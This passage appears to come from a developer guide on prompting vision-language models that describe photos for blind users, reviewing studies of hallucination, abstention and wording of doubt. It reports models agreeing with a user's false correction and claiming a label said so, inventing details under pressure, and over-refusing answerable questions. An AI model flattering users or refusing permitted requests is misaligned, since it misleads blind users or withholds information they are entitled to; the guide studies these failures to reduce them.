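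Huang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight the model gives to each part of its input as it computes the next word. With the checking prompt, attention to the image fell in 29 of the model's 32 layers, and the instructions took up 38% to 60% of the attention in the first 16 layers. Any extra text may cause some of this shift, and attention does not prove what caused an answer, but there is no sign that "verify" made the model examine the image more closely. The software also limited each answer to ten tokens, too few to write out a check. A current model that reasons at length before answering might benefit more from the prompt.

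### Using the check only when the model seems unsure

Because the prompt can turn correct answers into wrong ones, Huang and colleagues tried adding it only to risky questions. Their software first runs the photo and question through the model without generating an answer, and measures the model's uncertainty. For LLaVA, the measure is how widely the attention in one layer is spread across the input. For InstructBLIP, it is how low the probability of the most likely first word is. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the software adds the checking prompt. Otherwise, it sends the question unchanged. Huang and colleagues set the thresholds using 910 practice questions.

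The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of objects present that the model recognises. InstructBLIP's added prompt was only "Be careful."

| Model and absent objects | No added prompt | Always added | Added selectively | Questions that got the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 89.6 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, common | 86.4 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 5% |
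| LLaVA-1.5, often seen together | 81.0 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 6% |
| InstructBLIP, random | 88.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 | 10% |
| InstructBLIP, common | 83.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 14% |
| InstructBLIP, often seen together | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 14% |

Selective use of the prompt avoided the losses on easy questions, but its gains for LLaVA were tiny, and on LLaVA's hardest questions adding the prompt every time worked better. InstructBLIP gained more, and selective use was the best option in all three sets. The two models had different prompts and different measures of uncertainty, so the results don't show which of these explains why their results differed.

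The measures also missed most of the questions where the prompt would have helped. Adding the prompt only where it would correct LLaVA's answer, on 3% to 7% of questions, would have raised F1 to 92.4, 89.7 and 86.2.

This method might suit an app that answers questions about a photo, but it does not yet work for descriptions. When Huang and colleagues tried to predict which captions would contain an invented object, uncertainty measured before the model wrote the caption did no better than guessing (AUROC 44), while uncertainty measured during writing reached 63. Developers also can't access the necessary internal values in many commercial models. They could instead add the check to kinds of question that models often get wrong, such as those about small print, but would have to test that rule separately.

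### Having the model review its own draft

Simply asking a model to correct its own description has done little to improve it, though a second pass might seem more reliable than a warning because the model has a complete text to compare with the photo. In *SC-Captioner*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B write a caption and then correct it. The share of named objects that were right rose from 81.1% to 81.4%, and coverage fell from 48.4% to 48.3%. They observed that models asked to correct themselves may delete true details and add false ones, so nearly unchanged averages can hide changes in both directions.

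Zhang and colleagues then trained the model by rewarding good corrections. After training, the second pass raised coverage from 64.1% to 66.1%, but the share of named objects that were correct fell from 77.9% to 77.6%. The model still used its second pass mainly to add things it had missed. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) likewise reports that prompting alone changes a model's behaviour little and that effective self-correction remains rare.

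Presenting the draft as somebody else's work may help the model correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how text-only models respond to mistakes in their own output and to mistakes from an outside source. On one set of maths problems, models used 179.5% more words that signal a correction, such as "Wait", when the mistakes came from outside. A developer could send the photo and draft in a new conversation without mentioning who wrote the draft, though the maths result may not carry over to image descriptions.

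A reviewer can also receive a list of suspect words instead of having to find them. The system in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) gives a second model the image, the description and the words that a detector has flagged, and tells it to revise only those words. This should protect correct details from needless changes, but the correction depends on the detector flagging the right words.

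### An instruction that nobody tested alone

Developers often tell a model to describe only what is visible because the instruction seems sensible, and then credit it with the results of the whole prompt. In *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave several models a system prompt for guiding a blind person to an empty chair. The prompt defined an empty seat, asked for clear directions, told the model to leave out details such as colour, and told it not to include anything without a basis in the image. The researchers credit these instructions with reducing common problems.

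Li and colleagues tested each model on 13 scenes with three requests, running each request ten times. Raters judged GPT-4o's handling of obstacles correct in 84% of its 390 responses, compared with 82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every run used the full system prompt, including its line against hallucination, so the scores can't be used to tell whether that line helped. The scores also count missed obstacles as errors, not just invented ones.

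The instruction to describe only what is visible did not prevent every hallucination. In one example, GPT-4o warned the user about a "wet floor" sign that was not in the photo. A blind person might take an unnecessary detour or, after a few such warnings, stop believing accurate ones.

### Why the model can obey and still be wrong

A grounding instruction can help only if the model has some sign that a detail is doubtful. If the shadow on the stove looks like a kettle and the vision encoder produces tokens much like those for a real one, the model may give "kettle" a probability of 95%. Mentioning the kettle then follows the instruction to describe only what is visible, because the tokens contain evidence for one. The same may have happened when Gemini described a blurred tin of kidney beans as sliced strawberries. The instruction is more likely to help when the tokens contain little information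 about the object and the word comes mainly from the surrounding text.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) shows how strongly false visual information can affect a caption. For each of 108 COCO photos, the researchers chose an object that was not in it. Without interference, the model's one-sentence captions never mentioned the object, but 87% did after the researchers shifted the model's internal numbers for the image in the direction that represents that object. They did not test whether a grounding instruction would have prevented this, and an artificial change may be stronger than a natural misreading. But the model had no separate view of the photo to check the altered numbers against.

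Direct questions were more robust. When asked whether the missing object was in the image, the share of "yes" answers rose from 7% to only 12–19%, and changes unrelated to the object had a similar effect. Lee and colleagues similarly found that a model can often reject an object it has just described if asked about it separately. Asking about each claim in turn may therefore catch more mistakes than a general request to review the draft, but it takes more calls to the model.

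### A prompt to start from, and how to test each line

The following lines are untested examples. They apply the ideas above to an app for everyday photos:

1. Describe only what this photo shows.
2. Before you name an object, find the part of the photo that shows it.
3. Focus on the main object and any text on it.
4. Give a number or date only if every character is readable.
5. Name a room, place or time of day only if something in the photo identifies it.

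*CANVAS* (2026), a study of art descriptions for blind listeners, recommends an instruction similar to the fifth line, asking the model to separate observation from interpretation. Lines 4 and 5 also need another instruction telling the model what to say when a detail is unreadable, which the section on admitting doubt covers.

To find out what each line does, run the full prompt and then five versions that each leave out one line, using the same photos and settings. If more invented details appear without a line, it was helping. If only true details appear, it was costing coverage for nothing. The photos should include some on which the line ought to make a difference:

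| Line | Photos to include | Inventions it should prevent | True details it might remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A normal mix of users' photos | Unsupported claims of any kind | Small or dim objects |
| 2 | Dark or cluttered rooms | Objects that usually go together | Objects that are half hidden |
| 3 | Products in front of busy shelves | Mistakes about the background | People or obstacles in the background |
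| 4 | Labels with blurred or missing digits | Wrong doses and dates | Numbers that are blurred but readable |
| 5 | Close-ups and bare tabletops | Rooms and times of day | Settings that the photo does support |

Choosing photos this way greatly reduces the number the test needs. If a model invents digits in 40% of blurred labels without line 4 and in 20% with it, the formula from the section on measurement gives about 80 photos per prompt. The developer should still run the final prompt on a normal mix of photos, because the rate on difficult photos is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday use.

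If two lines in a prompt both stop the model from adding a kettle that isn't in the photo, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a developer might wrongly delete both. Also testing each line by itself and removing similar lines together can reveal this overlap. Making many comparisons raises the odds of a chance result, so any surprising result needs a second test on new photos.

The developer should repeat the tests when switching models, because the same prompt change can help one model and hurt another. In *Cure or Poison?* (2025), researchers placed the text of the prompt inside the picture. This reduced the share of Qwen2.5-VL's captions that named an absent object from 32.3% to 24.7%, but made LLaVA and InstructBLIP perform worse.

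## Prompt wordings that make a model invent

Some ordinary requests make a model more likely to commit the errors that grounding instructions are meant to prevent. For example, a blind user might photograph the front of a milk carton and say "Read me the expiry date" when the date is printed on the top. The model may then make up a plausible date, just as it may complete the words "On the stove is a" with a plausible object. Blind people can hardly avoid such requests, because they often can't tell whether the date is in the frame.

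### Asking about something that is not there

*When Prompts Override Vision* tests questions that assume an absent object is present. For each COCO photo, the researchers' software chose a missing object that often appears with the things pictured. One photo shows a baseball game with a bat but no baseball cap. The model first answered separate yes-or-no questions about the bat, the cap and a statue, a randomly chosen absent object. Another question then assumed the cap was there: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" The correct response was to say there was no cap. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models tested.

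| Model | Object present | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | Question assumes the plausible object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| Molmo-7B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 60.4% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1% | 95.2% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

LLaVA correctly answered 58.5% of direct questions about whether a plausible but absent object was in the image, but it corrected only 5.9% of questions that assumed the object was there. A newer model, Qwen3-VL, corrected 81.6% of such questions.

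The researchers conclude that most of these errors come from the wording of the question and from learned associations between objects, not from poor vision. As evidence, they retrained only the language part of LLaVA, and the share of false assumptions it corrected rose from 5.9% to 84.7%. Much of the visual information it needed was therefore already reaching the language part. However, the retrained model recognised fewer of the objects that were really in the image, 84.3% instead of 94.9%.

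The assumption may not explain the whole drop between the last two columns, because the form of the question changed too. A model can answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, but "What logo" calls for the name of a logo. In practice, prompts often combine the assumption that something is there with a request for its details, as in "Read me the expiry date."

A question about an absent object is more likely to mislead a model when the object resembles something in the photo. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 258 COCO photos, five of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions asked about absent lookalikes, such as a magazine when the photo showed a newspaper. On average, the models recognised the real object 97.4% of the time and correctly denied that the lookalike was there 77.8% of the time. When a question assumed the lookalike was there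 and asked about its position, they avoided accepting that assumption only 43.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the same kind of question named an unrelated absent object.

Reasoning lowered the average score on the lookalike questions from 60.9% to 40.2%, and all five models did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra text to turn weak visual cues into evidence that the absent object was there. The five models came from only two families, so others may behave differently, but a developer shouldn't count on reasoning to catch a false assumption.

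Some of these mistakes would be harmless. A person who asks where the magazine is may be glad to learn where the newspaper is. But if someone asks for the dose on "this ibuprofen" while holding a similar box of another drug, the answer may seem to confirm that they have the right box.

The app's own prompt can contain a false assumption too. A shopping app might send "Read the label on this product" with every photo, even when the photo shows the back of someone's hand instead of a product. "If a label is visible, read it" assumes less. For important details, the app could first ask whether the detail is visible, then ask what it says only if the answer is yes. In both tests, models handled the direct question better, but neither test combined the two steps. A false "no" at the first step would also hide text that the model could have read.

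### Insisting on an answer

A user in a hurry might say, "Just tell me the dose, don't say you can't read it." A developer can put the same pressure on the model in every conversation by writing "Always answer the question" in the system prompt.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested five levels of pressure on nine open models. They generated 800 images in which the requested name or time was unreadable or the requested object was missing. For a name badge, the five prompts were roughly:

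1. Is the name clearly visible? Answer yes or no.
2. Please try to transcribe it.
3. Transcribe it accurately.
4. You are required to transcribe it.
5. Give the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

Fixed rules determined whether each answer counted as a hallucination. Separately, GPT-4o-mini graded each answer for fabrication, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for several made-up details. It received the prompt and the answer but not the image.

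Stronger pressure usually raised the hallucination rate. Between the first and fifth levels, it rose from 38.6% to 63.8% for DeepSeek-VL-7B and from 21.4% to 37.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL2.5-8B's rate stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% at every level. Gemma-4-E4B's rate rose from 1.5% at the first level to 13.5% at the third, then fell to 0.1% at the fifth.

The paper gives conflicting averages across the five levels. In the text, they range from 3.42% for InternVL2.5 to 61.80% for DeepSeek, but the table gives 14.40% and 52.18% for the same two models. For InternVL2.5, only the table's average fits the rates at each level.

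One model's answers about an unreadable clock show how pressure can produce a false reading. The model first answered that the time was not clearly visible. At the third level of pressure it gave the time as about 10:10, and at the fourth it added that clock and watch advertisements often use this time. At the fifth it gave 9:07. The 10:10 guess probably came from what clocks in pictures usually show, and a listener could not have known that.

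A lower hallucination rate under strong pressure isn't always better. When asked for the name on an unreadable badge, one model invented text at the third and fourth pressure levels but declined at the fifth, citing privacy. That answer counts as a refusal, but it would lead a blind user to wrongly conclude that the badge was readable.

The prompts differed in more than tone, although Jiang and colleagues describe tone as the only thing that changed. The first level asks whether the name is visible, which is easier than reading it. In the missing-object tests, the two strongest prompts also tell the model to answer "PRESENT" when in doubt. 83 of the 800 images also failed an automated check against the design rules, so some answers counted as inventions may have been correct. The results are good evidence against demanding an answer, but they don't show how much of the harm comes from a stern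 tone alone.

Developers may have a reason to add such pressure. In the VisionPal study, the model declined many reading requests because it treated the text as sensitive. An instruction such as "Read names, addresses and medical text aloud when they are legible" addresses those refusals without pushing the model to read illegible text.

### Fixed numbers, forms and vivid prose

The risks in this part follow from how models choose words, and the examples are illustrations, not test results.

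A user might ask, "What are the five things on my desk?" when the photo shows only a laptop, a mug and a phone. To reach five, the model may invent a pen and a notebook, because those words are likely in a list of things on a desk. It could instead add something true but trivial, such as the mug's handle. The wording "List up to five things" lets the model stop at three.

A form with required fields creates the same problem, for example when a shopping app requires an expiry date and the user has photographed only the front of a tin. Some model services can also force the output into an exact format by blocking any token that doesn't fit. If the format accepts only a date, the model can't write "not visible", regardless of the rest of the prompt. The developer has to make the field optional or add "not visible" as a permitted value.

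Requests for vivid prose can also call for details that the photo lacks, though less obviously. A grandmother might send a birthday photo and ask, "Describe it so I feel I was there." Vivid writing usually includes sounds, smells and feelings, so the model may add the sound of laughter or the smell of candles, which a photo can't record. It may also invent visual details that suit the mood, such as afternoon sunlight.

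She asked for more than a plain list, so the prompt could ask for precise words for the colours, clothes and facial expressions in the photo. That allows a lively description without encouraging the model to make up a story.

### Agreeing with the user's mistake

A user's mistaken belief can lead a model to change a correct answer. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, observed eight blind and low-vision people using ChatGPT with a live camera. One participant held two spray bottles, and ChatGPT correctly identified the scent of both as ruby grapefruit. She asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus. ChatGPT switched to peppermint citrus, and when she asked what the label said, it claimed the label said peppermint citrus. It later apologised for its original answer.

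Asking again didn't help the participant because the wrong scent was already part of the conversation. Starting a new conversation with an open question, such as "What scent is this?", would have kept it out of the model's input. She said that ChatGPT tended to say yes, and that if she asked whether there were signs, it would assume there were some.

In the same study, ChatGPT also made guesses that nobody had suggested. When a participant asked for the calories in juice cartons, it answered that they typically had around 150 to 170 per serving and told her to check the label. The cartons in the test had 35 or 100 calories. Chang and colleagues did not measure how often such errors happened, and the feature they tested dates from late 2024.

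Later commercial models still accept false assumptions. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) included 200 misleading questions, like asking how serious the cancer is in a scan that shows none. GPT-5.1 hallucinated on 17% of them and Gemini 3 Pro on 30.5%, compared with only 11.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller and older model. On 200 questions that the models should have declined to answer, the rates were 82% for GPT-5.1 and 86.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. That set covers impossible questions in general, such as one about the last digit of pi, so its results are weak evidence of how often models invent details outside a photo's frame.

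The automatic scoring matched human annotations on only 74% of answers and flagged too many as hallucinations, so the true rates may be lower. The researchers also tested reworded questions on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but they changed the images too, so the effect of the wording can't be isolated from those results.

Zhou and colleagues partly blame training that rewards models for seeming helpful. They compared four sizes of InternVL3.5 at different stages of training. At every size, the final version hallucinated on more of the misleading questions than the earliest one did. The 8B model's rate, for example, rose from 18.5% to 36.5%. But in the 30B model, the whole increase came before the last stage of reinforcement learning, so that stage can't be the only cause.

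A system prompt could tell the model to treat the user's claims about the picture as unconfirmed and check the image again before agreeing. It should not tell the model to stand by its first answer, because users are sometimes right. The woman who knew what was next to her dogs, for instance, had good reason to correct Be My AI.

### A checklist for reviewing a prompt

The last column gives the basis for thinking that each wording causes errors. The suggested changes all rest on reasoning and need testing.

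| Wording to look for | Possible change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a detail that may be missing: "Read the expiry date" | "If an expiry date is visible, read it" | Experiment |
| Assumes what every photo shows: "Read this product's label" | "If the photo shows a label, read it" | Reasoning, from experiments on questions |
| Demands an answer: "Never refuse" | Delete it, and name the sensitive text the model may read | Experiment, though some models resisted |
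| Tells the model to say yes when unsure | Keep it only where a missed object is worse than a false alarm, as with steps | Experiment, mixed with changes in tone |
| Sets an exact number: "List five objects" | "List up to five objects" | Reasoning |
| Requires every field of a form | Accept "not visible" in each field | Reasoning |
| Asks for atmosphere: "Bring the scene to life" | Ask for exact colours, clothes and expressions | Reasoning |
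| Tells the model to trust or please the user | "Check the image before agreeing" | Reasoning, from observed conversations and tests of misleading questions |

You can test a change in wording by photographing each object twice, once with the requested detail in view and once with it out of view, and running the old and new wordings on both photos. The photo without the detail shows whether the model still invents it, and the photo with the detail shows whether the new wording makes the model miss it.

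## Telling the model to admit doubt or decline

Even if a prompt doesn't demand an answer, it has to tell the model what to write when the photo doesn't contain one. Researchers use the term "abstention" for when a model states that it cannot answer from the image.

### Two opposite errors

A model can make the mistake of answering a question that the photo doesn't settle, which usually means inventing something. It can also decline a question it could have answered, so a blind person misses information that was in the photo. VisionPal, the app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues tested, made both errors. It even answered confidently about unreadable text.

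Two measures capture these errors:

precision = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all questions declined

recall = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all unanswerable questions

Low recall means the model answers when it should decline, and low precision means it declines when it should answer. F1 combines recall and precision here, as it combined precision and coverage in the section on measurement.

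Suppose a developer tries two prompts on 70 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Answerable questions declined | 3 of 70 | 18 of 70 |
| Precision | 80% | 60% |
| Recall | 40% | 90% |
| F1 | 53% | 72% |
| Right choice between answering and declining | 79 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

Prompt B has a much higher F1, but both prompts lead to the right choice 79 times. Switching from A to B prevents 15 probable inventions but also loses 15 answers the user could have had. The switch is worthwhile for reading medicine labels, but perhaps not for sorting socks.

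F1 can also make a uselessly cautious tool look better than it is. A tool that declined all 100 questions would have a precision of 30%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 46%, not far below prompt A. These scores also don't measure whether the answers were right. If the model misread ten of the labels it answered questions about, nothing in the table would change, so developers also need the share of answerable questions the model answered correctly.

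### An instruction tested on blind people's questions

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, ran the test closest to this use. They took 600 photos from VizWiz with the questions that blind people had asked about them. For 230 of these (38%), most earlier crowd workers had judged that the question could not be answered from the photo. Six models answered all 600 questions, with and without an added instruction.

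The instruction told the model that it was helping blind and low-vision people. It defined a question as unanswerable if the image was too blurry, too bright or dark, obstructed or badly framed, or if the object or text in question wasn't visible. It ended with "Abstain from answering if the question is unanswerable."

Each cell in the table shows the figure without the instruction, then the figure with it. The share of answerable questions declined is an estimate from the published precision and recall.

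| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% / 88% | 26% / 36% | 73% / 71% |
| Gemini | 14% / 51% | 2% / 17% | 24% / 57% |
| LLaVA | 14% / 74% | 2% / 20% | 24% / 72% |
| Qwen-VL | 42% / 84% | 11% / 29% | 52% / 72% |
| BLIP-2 | 16% / 73% | 8% / 32% | 24% / 65% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% / 72% | 4% / 40% | 17% / 61% |

The instruction helped the models that seldom declined without it. When one user asked for the expiry date on a package of non-dairy cheese, Gemini without the instruction gave a date, although none was visible. LLaVA had the best trade-off, as its rate of declining rose by 60 percentage points on unanswerable questions and by about 18 on answerable ones. GPT-4V was already cautious, and the instruction did it more harm than good. Developers should therefore measure how often a model declines before telling it to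 decline more.

Two other methods worked less well. Asking a model to find problems in its answer and then revise it raised LLaVA's recall only from 14% to 23% and lowered GPT-4V's from 82% to 70%. Generating five answers and picking the most consistent one made little difference for most models.

All six models are now several generations old, and experts often disagreed with the crowd's labels, which matters for anyone building a similar test. Huh and colleagues had also hired people with experience of describing images for blind people. These experts answered 99 of the 230 questions the crowd had labelled unanswerable and declined 61 of the others. By these counts, they agreed with the crowd on 73% of questions, although the paper reports 52%. Measured against the crowd's labels, the experts' F1 was 62%, lower than GPT-4V's.

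Many of these disagreements are over questions that can be partly answered from the photo. One user asked for all the spices in a cabinet. The crowd labeled the question "unanswerable", but the expert named five seasonings and a tea bag, and said that other jars had no visible label. The expert's reply would be much more useful to a cook. Researchers still use VizWiz's labels to decide when a model should abstain, for example in *Lost in Contrast* (2026). But a developer's own test set should have a third label for partly answerable questions.

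### When the model declines almost everything

In November, *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a stricter system prompt, which told the model to reply with exactly "unanswerable" if a key object was missing, the question made no sense, or the answer needed knowledge not in the image. The prompt ended with "Do not guess or hallucinate an answer."

LLaVA-1.6 7B received the prompt with multiple-choice questions that included an option to decline. One dataset, UNK-VQA, makes questions unanswerable by changing a word or swapping the picture. The other, MM-UPD, pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the prompt, then the figure with it.

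| Test | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 37.5% / 6.1% | 33.2% / 93.8% |
| MM-UPD, right answer missing from the options | 81.1% / 75.7% | 32.3% / 56.1% |
| MM-UPD, options don't fit the question | 78.8% / 73.8% | 65.3% / 87.2% |
| MM-UPD, question doesn't fit the image | 76.3% / 63.0% | 78.1% / 97.1% |

On UNK-VQA, the model lost five in six of its correct answers when given the prompt. Its accuracy there was already low without the prompt, since guessing among four options would give 25%. On MM-UPD, where it answered most normal questions correctly, the prompt lowered accuracy by only 5 to 13 points. Telling a model to be cautious may reduce its accuracy most on hard images, such as blurred photos, but two datasets can't establish that.

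The same prompt had a quite different effect on another model, Qwen3.5-2B. On UNK-VQA, it declined 16.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 12.6%, and its correct answers hardly changed. It declined 63.0% of questions that didn't fit the image, up from 44.2%, and lost less than one point on answerable questions.

Hasanov and colleagues' own method adjusts numbers inside the model instead of adding a prompt. Most app developers can't make such adjustments. On UNK-VQA, the method raised LLaVA's correct refusals to 50.3% and lowered its correct answers only to 31.5%.

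Other tests also found models declining too much. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA labelled 96.7% of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable, but it did the same to almost all the answerable ones, although the prompt told it to do so only when appropriate. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested questions that people might ask a household robot, half of them unanswerable. A detailed prompt raised one system's recall from 27.2% to 99.5% and its F1 from 36.8% to 66.4%, but declining every question would have given an F1 of 66.7%.

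Wu and colleagues also compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-VL-32B declined to answer 31.3% of unanswerable questions without reasoning, but only 21.7% with it. The best model in their main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.8%, compared with 91.2% for people.

### Refusals for the wrong reason

In Huh and colleagues' test, one blind user asked for an expiry date and GPT-4V replied, "Sorry, I can't provide help with that request." This counts as an abstention, but the user can't tell from it whether the date is blurred, out of frame or something the app refuses to read.

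In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (October 2026), Suresh, Dayal and colleagues studied how instructions affect the reason a model gives for refusing to answer. They gave three models 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images from the MoHoBench dataset. A judge model then sorted the responses into attempted answers, refusals that cited a lack of visual evidence, refusals on safety grounds, and refusals with no clear reason.

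The researchers compared three instructions. The evidence instruction told the model to refuse and explain if the question "does not have enough evidence in the image or is uncertain". The general instruction was "If the following request should not be answered, refuse and briefly explain why." The safety instruction told the model to refuse harmful requests and answer others normally. It served as a comparison because none of the questions was harmful.

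The table shows the share of questions each model refused, with the share it refused for lack of evidence in brackets.

| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (8.6%) | 26.6% (18.7%) | 34.7% (24.4%) |
| Safety, before the question | 27.1% (16.0%) | 32.9% (19.3%) | 33.1% (23.2%) |
| General, before the question | 55.3% (37.3%) | 57.4% (40.8%) | 56.2% (43.9%) |
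| General, after the question | 47.0% (32.6%) | 45.0% (34.1%) | 62.0% (47.9%) |
| Evidence, before the question | 40.9% (31.7%) | 65.4% (55.2%) | 65.0% (55.8%) |
| Evidence, after the question | 33.3% (26.3%) | 57.3% (49.4%) | 79.9% (71.2%) |

When the general instruction came before the question, 67% to 78% of refusals cited missing evidence, compared with 78% to 86% for the evidence instruction in the same place. A prompt that names the reason for refusing therefore makes the user more likely to hear that reason.

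The position of the instruction also mattered. Moving the evidence instruction after the question made the two InternVL models refuse less and Qwen refuse more. Moving an instruction switched the model between answering and refusing on 14% to 24% of questions. A system prompt always comes before the user's question, but an app can also add a line after the question, so developers can try both positions.

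The study can't show whether these instructions harm responses to answerable questions, because it tested them only with unanswerable ones. About a third of the questions were also subjective or philosophical, unlike practical questions such as what a tin contains. Up to 9% of responses mixed a refusal with an attempt to answer, and a listener may remember only the attempt.

### What a useful refusal contains

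*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) argues that models should explain which visual evidence is missing, hidden or not clear enough. A blind person can act on each of these explanations. If the date on a packet is outside the photo, they can turn the packet over. If a thumb covers the date, they can move the thumb, and if the print is too small, they can hold the phone closer.

A refusal with no explanation can also make people blame themselves. According to *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), users who get no specific feedback treat the model's failure as their own. They often can't tell whether the photo was bad or the model misread a good one.

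A good refusal also includes whatever the model can read in the photo. For a bottle with a blurred date, the reply could be "The label reads ibuprofen, 200 mg. The expiry date is too blurred to read. Try holding the phone steady, a little further away." This is more useful than "Please upload a clearer image", which doesn't tell the user what the label says, which part is blurred or how to take a better photo.

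A new photo won't always help, since a curved bottle under a bright lamp may still be unreadable after several attempts. The model should direct the user to a person when new photos fail or when a wrong answer could do serious harm. It can do this only if the prompt lists the human help the app offers, such as Be My AI's volunteers.

### How the wording of doubt affects trust

Sometimes the evidence supports a guess but not a firm statement, and how the model words that uncertainty may affect whether a listener notices a mistake. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), using captions from Microsoft software that also gave each caption a confidence score.

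They first showed six blind Twitter users a set of tweets and warned them some captions would be wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton disputed the claim that America's "best days are behind us". The caption began "I am not really confident", then described a man doing a skateboard trick. The photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One participant suggested the tweet would make sense if the skateboarder was an older man. She had said she always checks a photo with her daughter before sharing it, but admitted she would probably have shared this one.

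The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Each person heard ten tweets with captions in one of four wordings. Two stressed that the caption might be right, either in numbers ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") or in words ("I'm really confident"). The other two stressed that it might be wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong" or "There's a small chance I could be wrong").

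| Average rating | "Chance it's right" | "Chance I'm wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in captions that didn't fit the tweet (three-point scale) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Help in understanding the image, captions that didn't fit (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Help in understanding the image, captions that fitted (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

MacLeod and colleagues recommend stressing the chance of error, because this made people more sceptical of captions that didn't fit the tweet, and all of those captions were at least partly wrong. Expressing uncertainty in numbers worked as well as expressing it in words.

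The effects are small, and the evidence is weaker than it looks. The statistical tests appear to treat about 400 ratings as independent, although they came from 100 people. Some of the captions that fitted their tweets were also wrong. One described a bear in the water when the photo showed two otters, and another described broccoli on a plate of pasta with pesto. Stressing the chance of error made people rate the captions that fitted as slightly more helpful. The wording may therefore help listeners reject a caption that already sounds odd, but not a plausible error such as the kettle in the kitchen.

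Models can also write "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong", but they generate the number the same way as any other text. Hasanov and colleagues asked LLaVA to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, then counted answers with low ratings as refusals. On UNK-VQA, this raised correct refusals from 33.2% to 48.4% but lowered correct answers from 37.5% to 29.2%. The method made almost no difference when the right answer was missing from the options. "Might be" is safer than a percentage, which would suggest more precision than the model has.

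### Whether people stop listening to warnings

There is some evidence that constant hedging may tire listeners until they ignore it. MacLeod and colleagues' participants noticed the warnings but often laughed at them. One mocked the software for hedging about whether a plate held pasta and broccoli. Another called the confidence levels the least useful information he had heard, because he already knew that a computer had written the captions. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), a participant likewise reported never fully trusting the app, and users like these learn nothing new from a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

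Huh and colleagues asked 20 blind people to rate answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and human experts. They found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurry photos repetitive and unnecessary, except when the remarks explained why it couldn't answer. They trusted Gemini's short answers partly because those answers expressed less doubt. Sighted raters who could see the photos found Gemini's answers significantly less correct than the others. Expressing doubt can therefore lead users to trust a tool less than a more confident one that is wrong more often.

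These were single sessions, so they can't show how quickly people start ignoring warnings in daily use. Removing all hedges isn't a good solution either. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) warns that people may rely too much on AI that can't communicate its errors.

A hedge is useful only if the model uses it more often on false claims than on true ones. Suppose 100 of a tool's 1,000 claims are invented, and the model hedges 60 of those and 45 of the 900 true ones. A hedged claim is then false 57% of the time and an unhedged one about 4% of the time, so the listener has good reason to check the hedged claims. If the model hedges everything, a hedged claim is false 10% of the time, and the listener learns nothing from the hedges. A developer who records which claims are hedged can calculate the error rates for hedged and unhedged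 claims, and remove the hedging instruction if they are close.

### Lines to add to the prompt

These lines continue the example prompt from the section on describing only what is visible. They are also untested.

6. If you cannot make out a detail the user asked for, name the detail and the reason: blurred, covered, too small or outside the photo.
7. Still report the parts you can read.
8. Suggest one specific change to the photo, such as turning the packet over.
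9. If a second photo also fails, or the unreadable detail concerns medicine, allergies or money, suggest the "Ask a person" button.
10. Use "might be" only for the claim that is in doubt, and mention the photo's quality only if it affects the answer.

The test set for these lines needs some photos in which the requested detail is readable, some in which it is partly readable and some in which it is unreadable. Labellers should also check the model's reasons and suggestions, because it can invent those too. For example, "The date is on the bottom of the tin" is invented if the photo doesn't show the bottom, and could send someone looking for a date that isn't there.

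## Giving the model context about the page and the user's purpose

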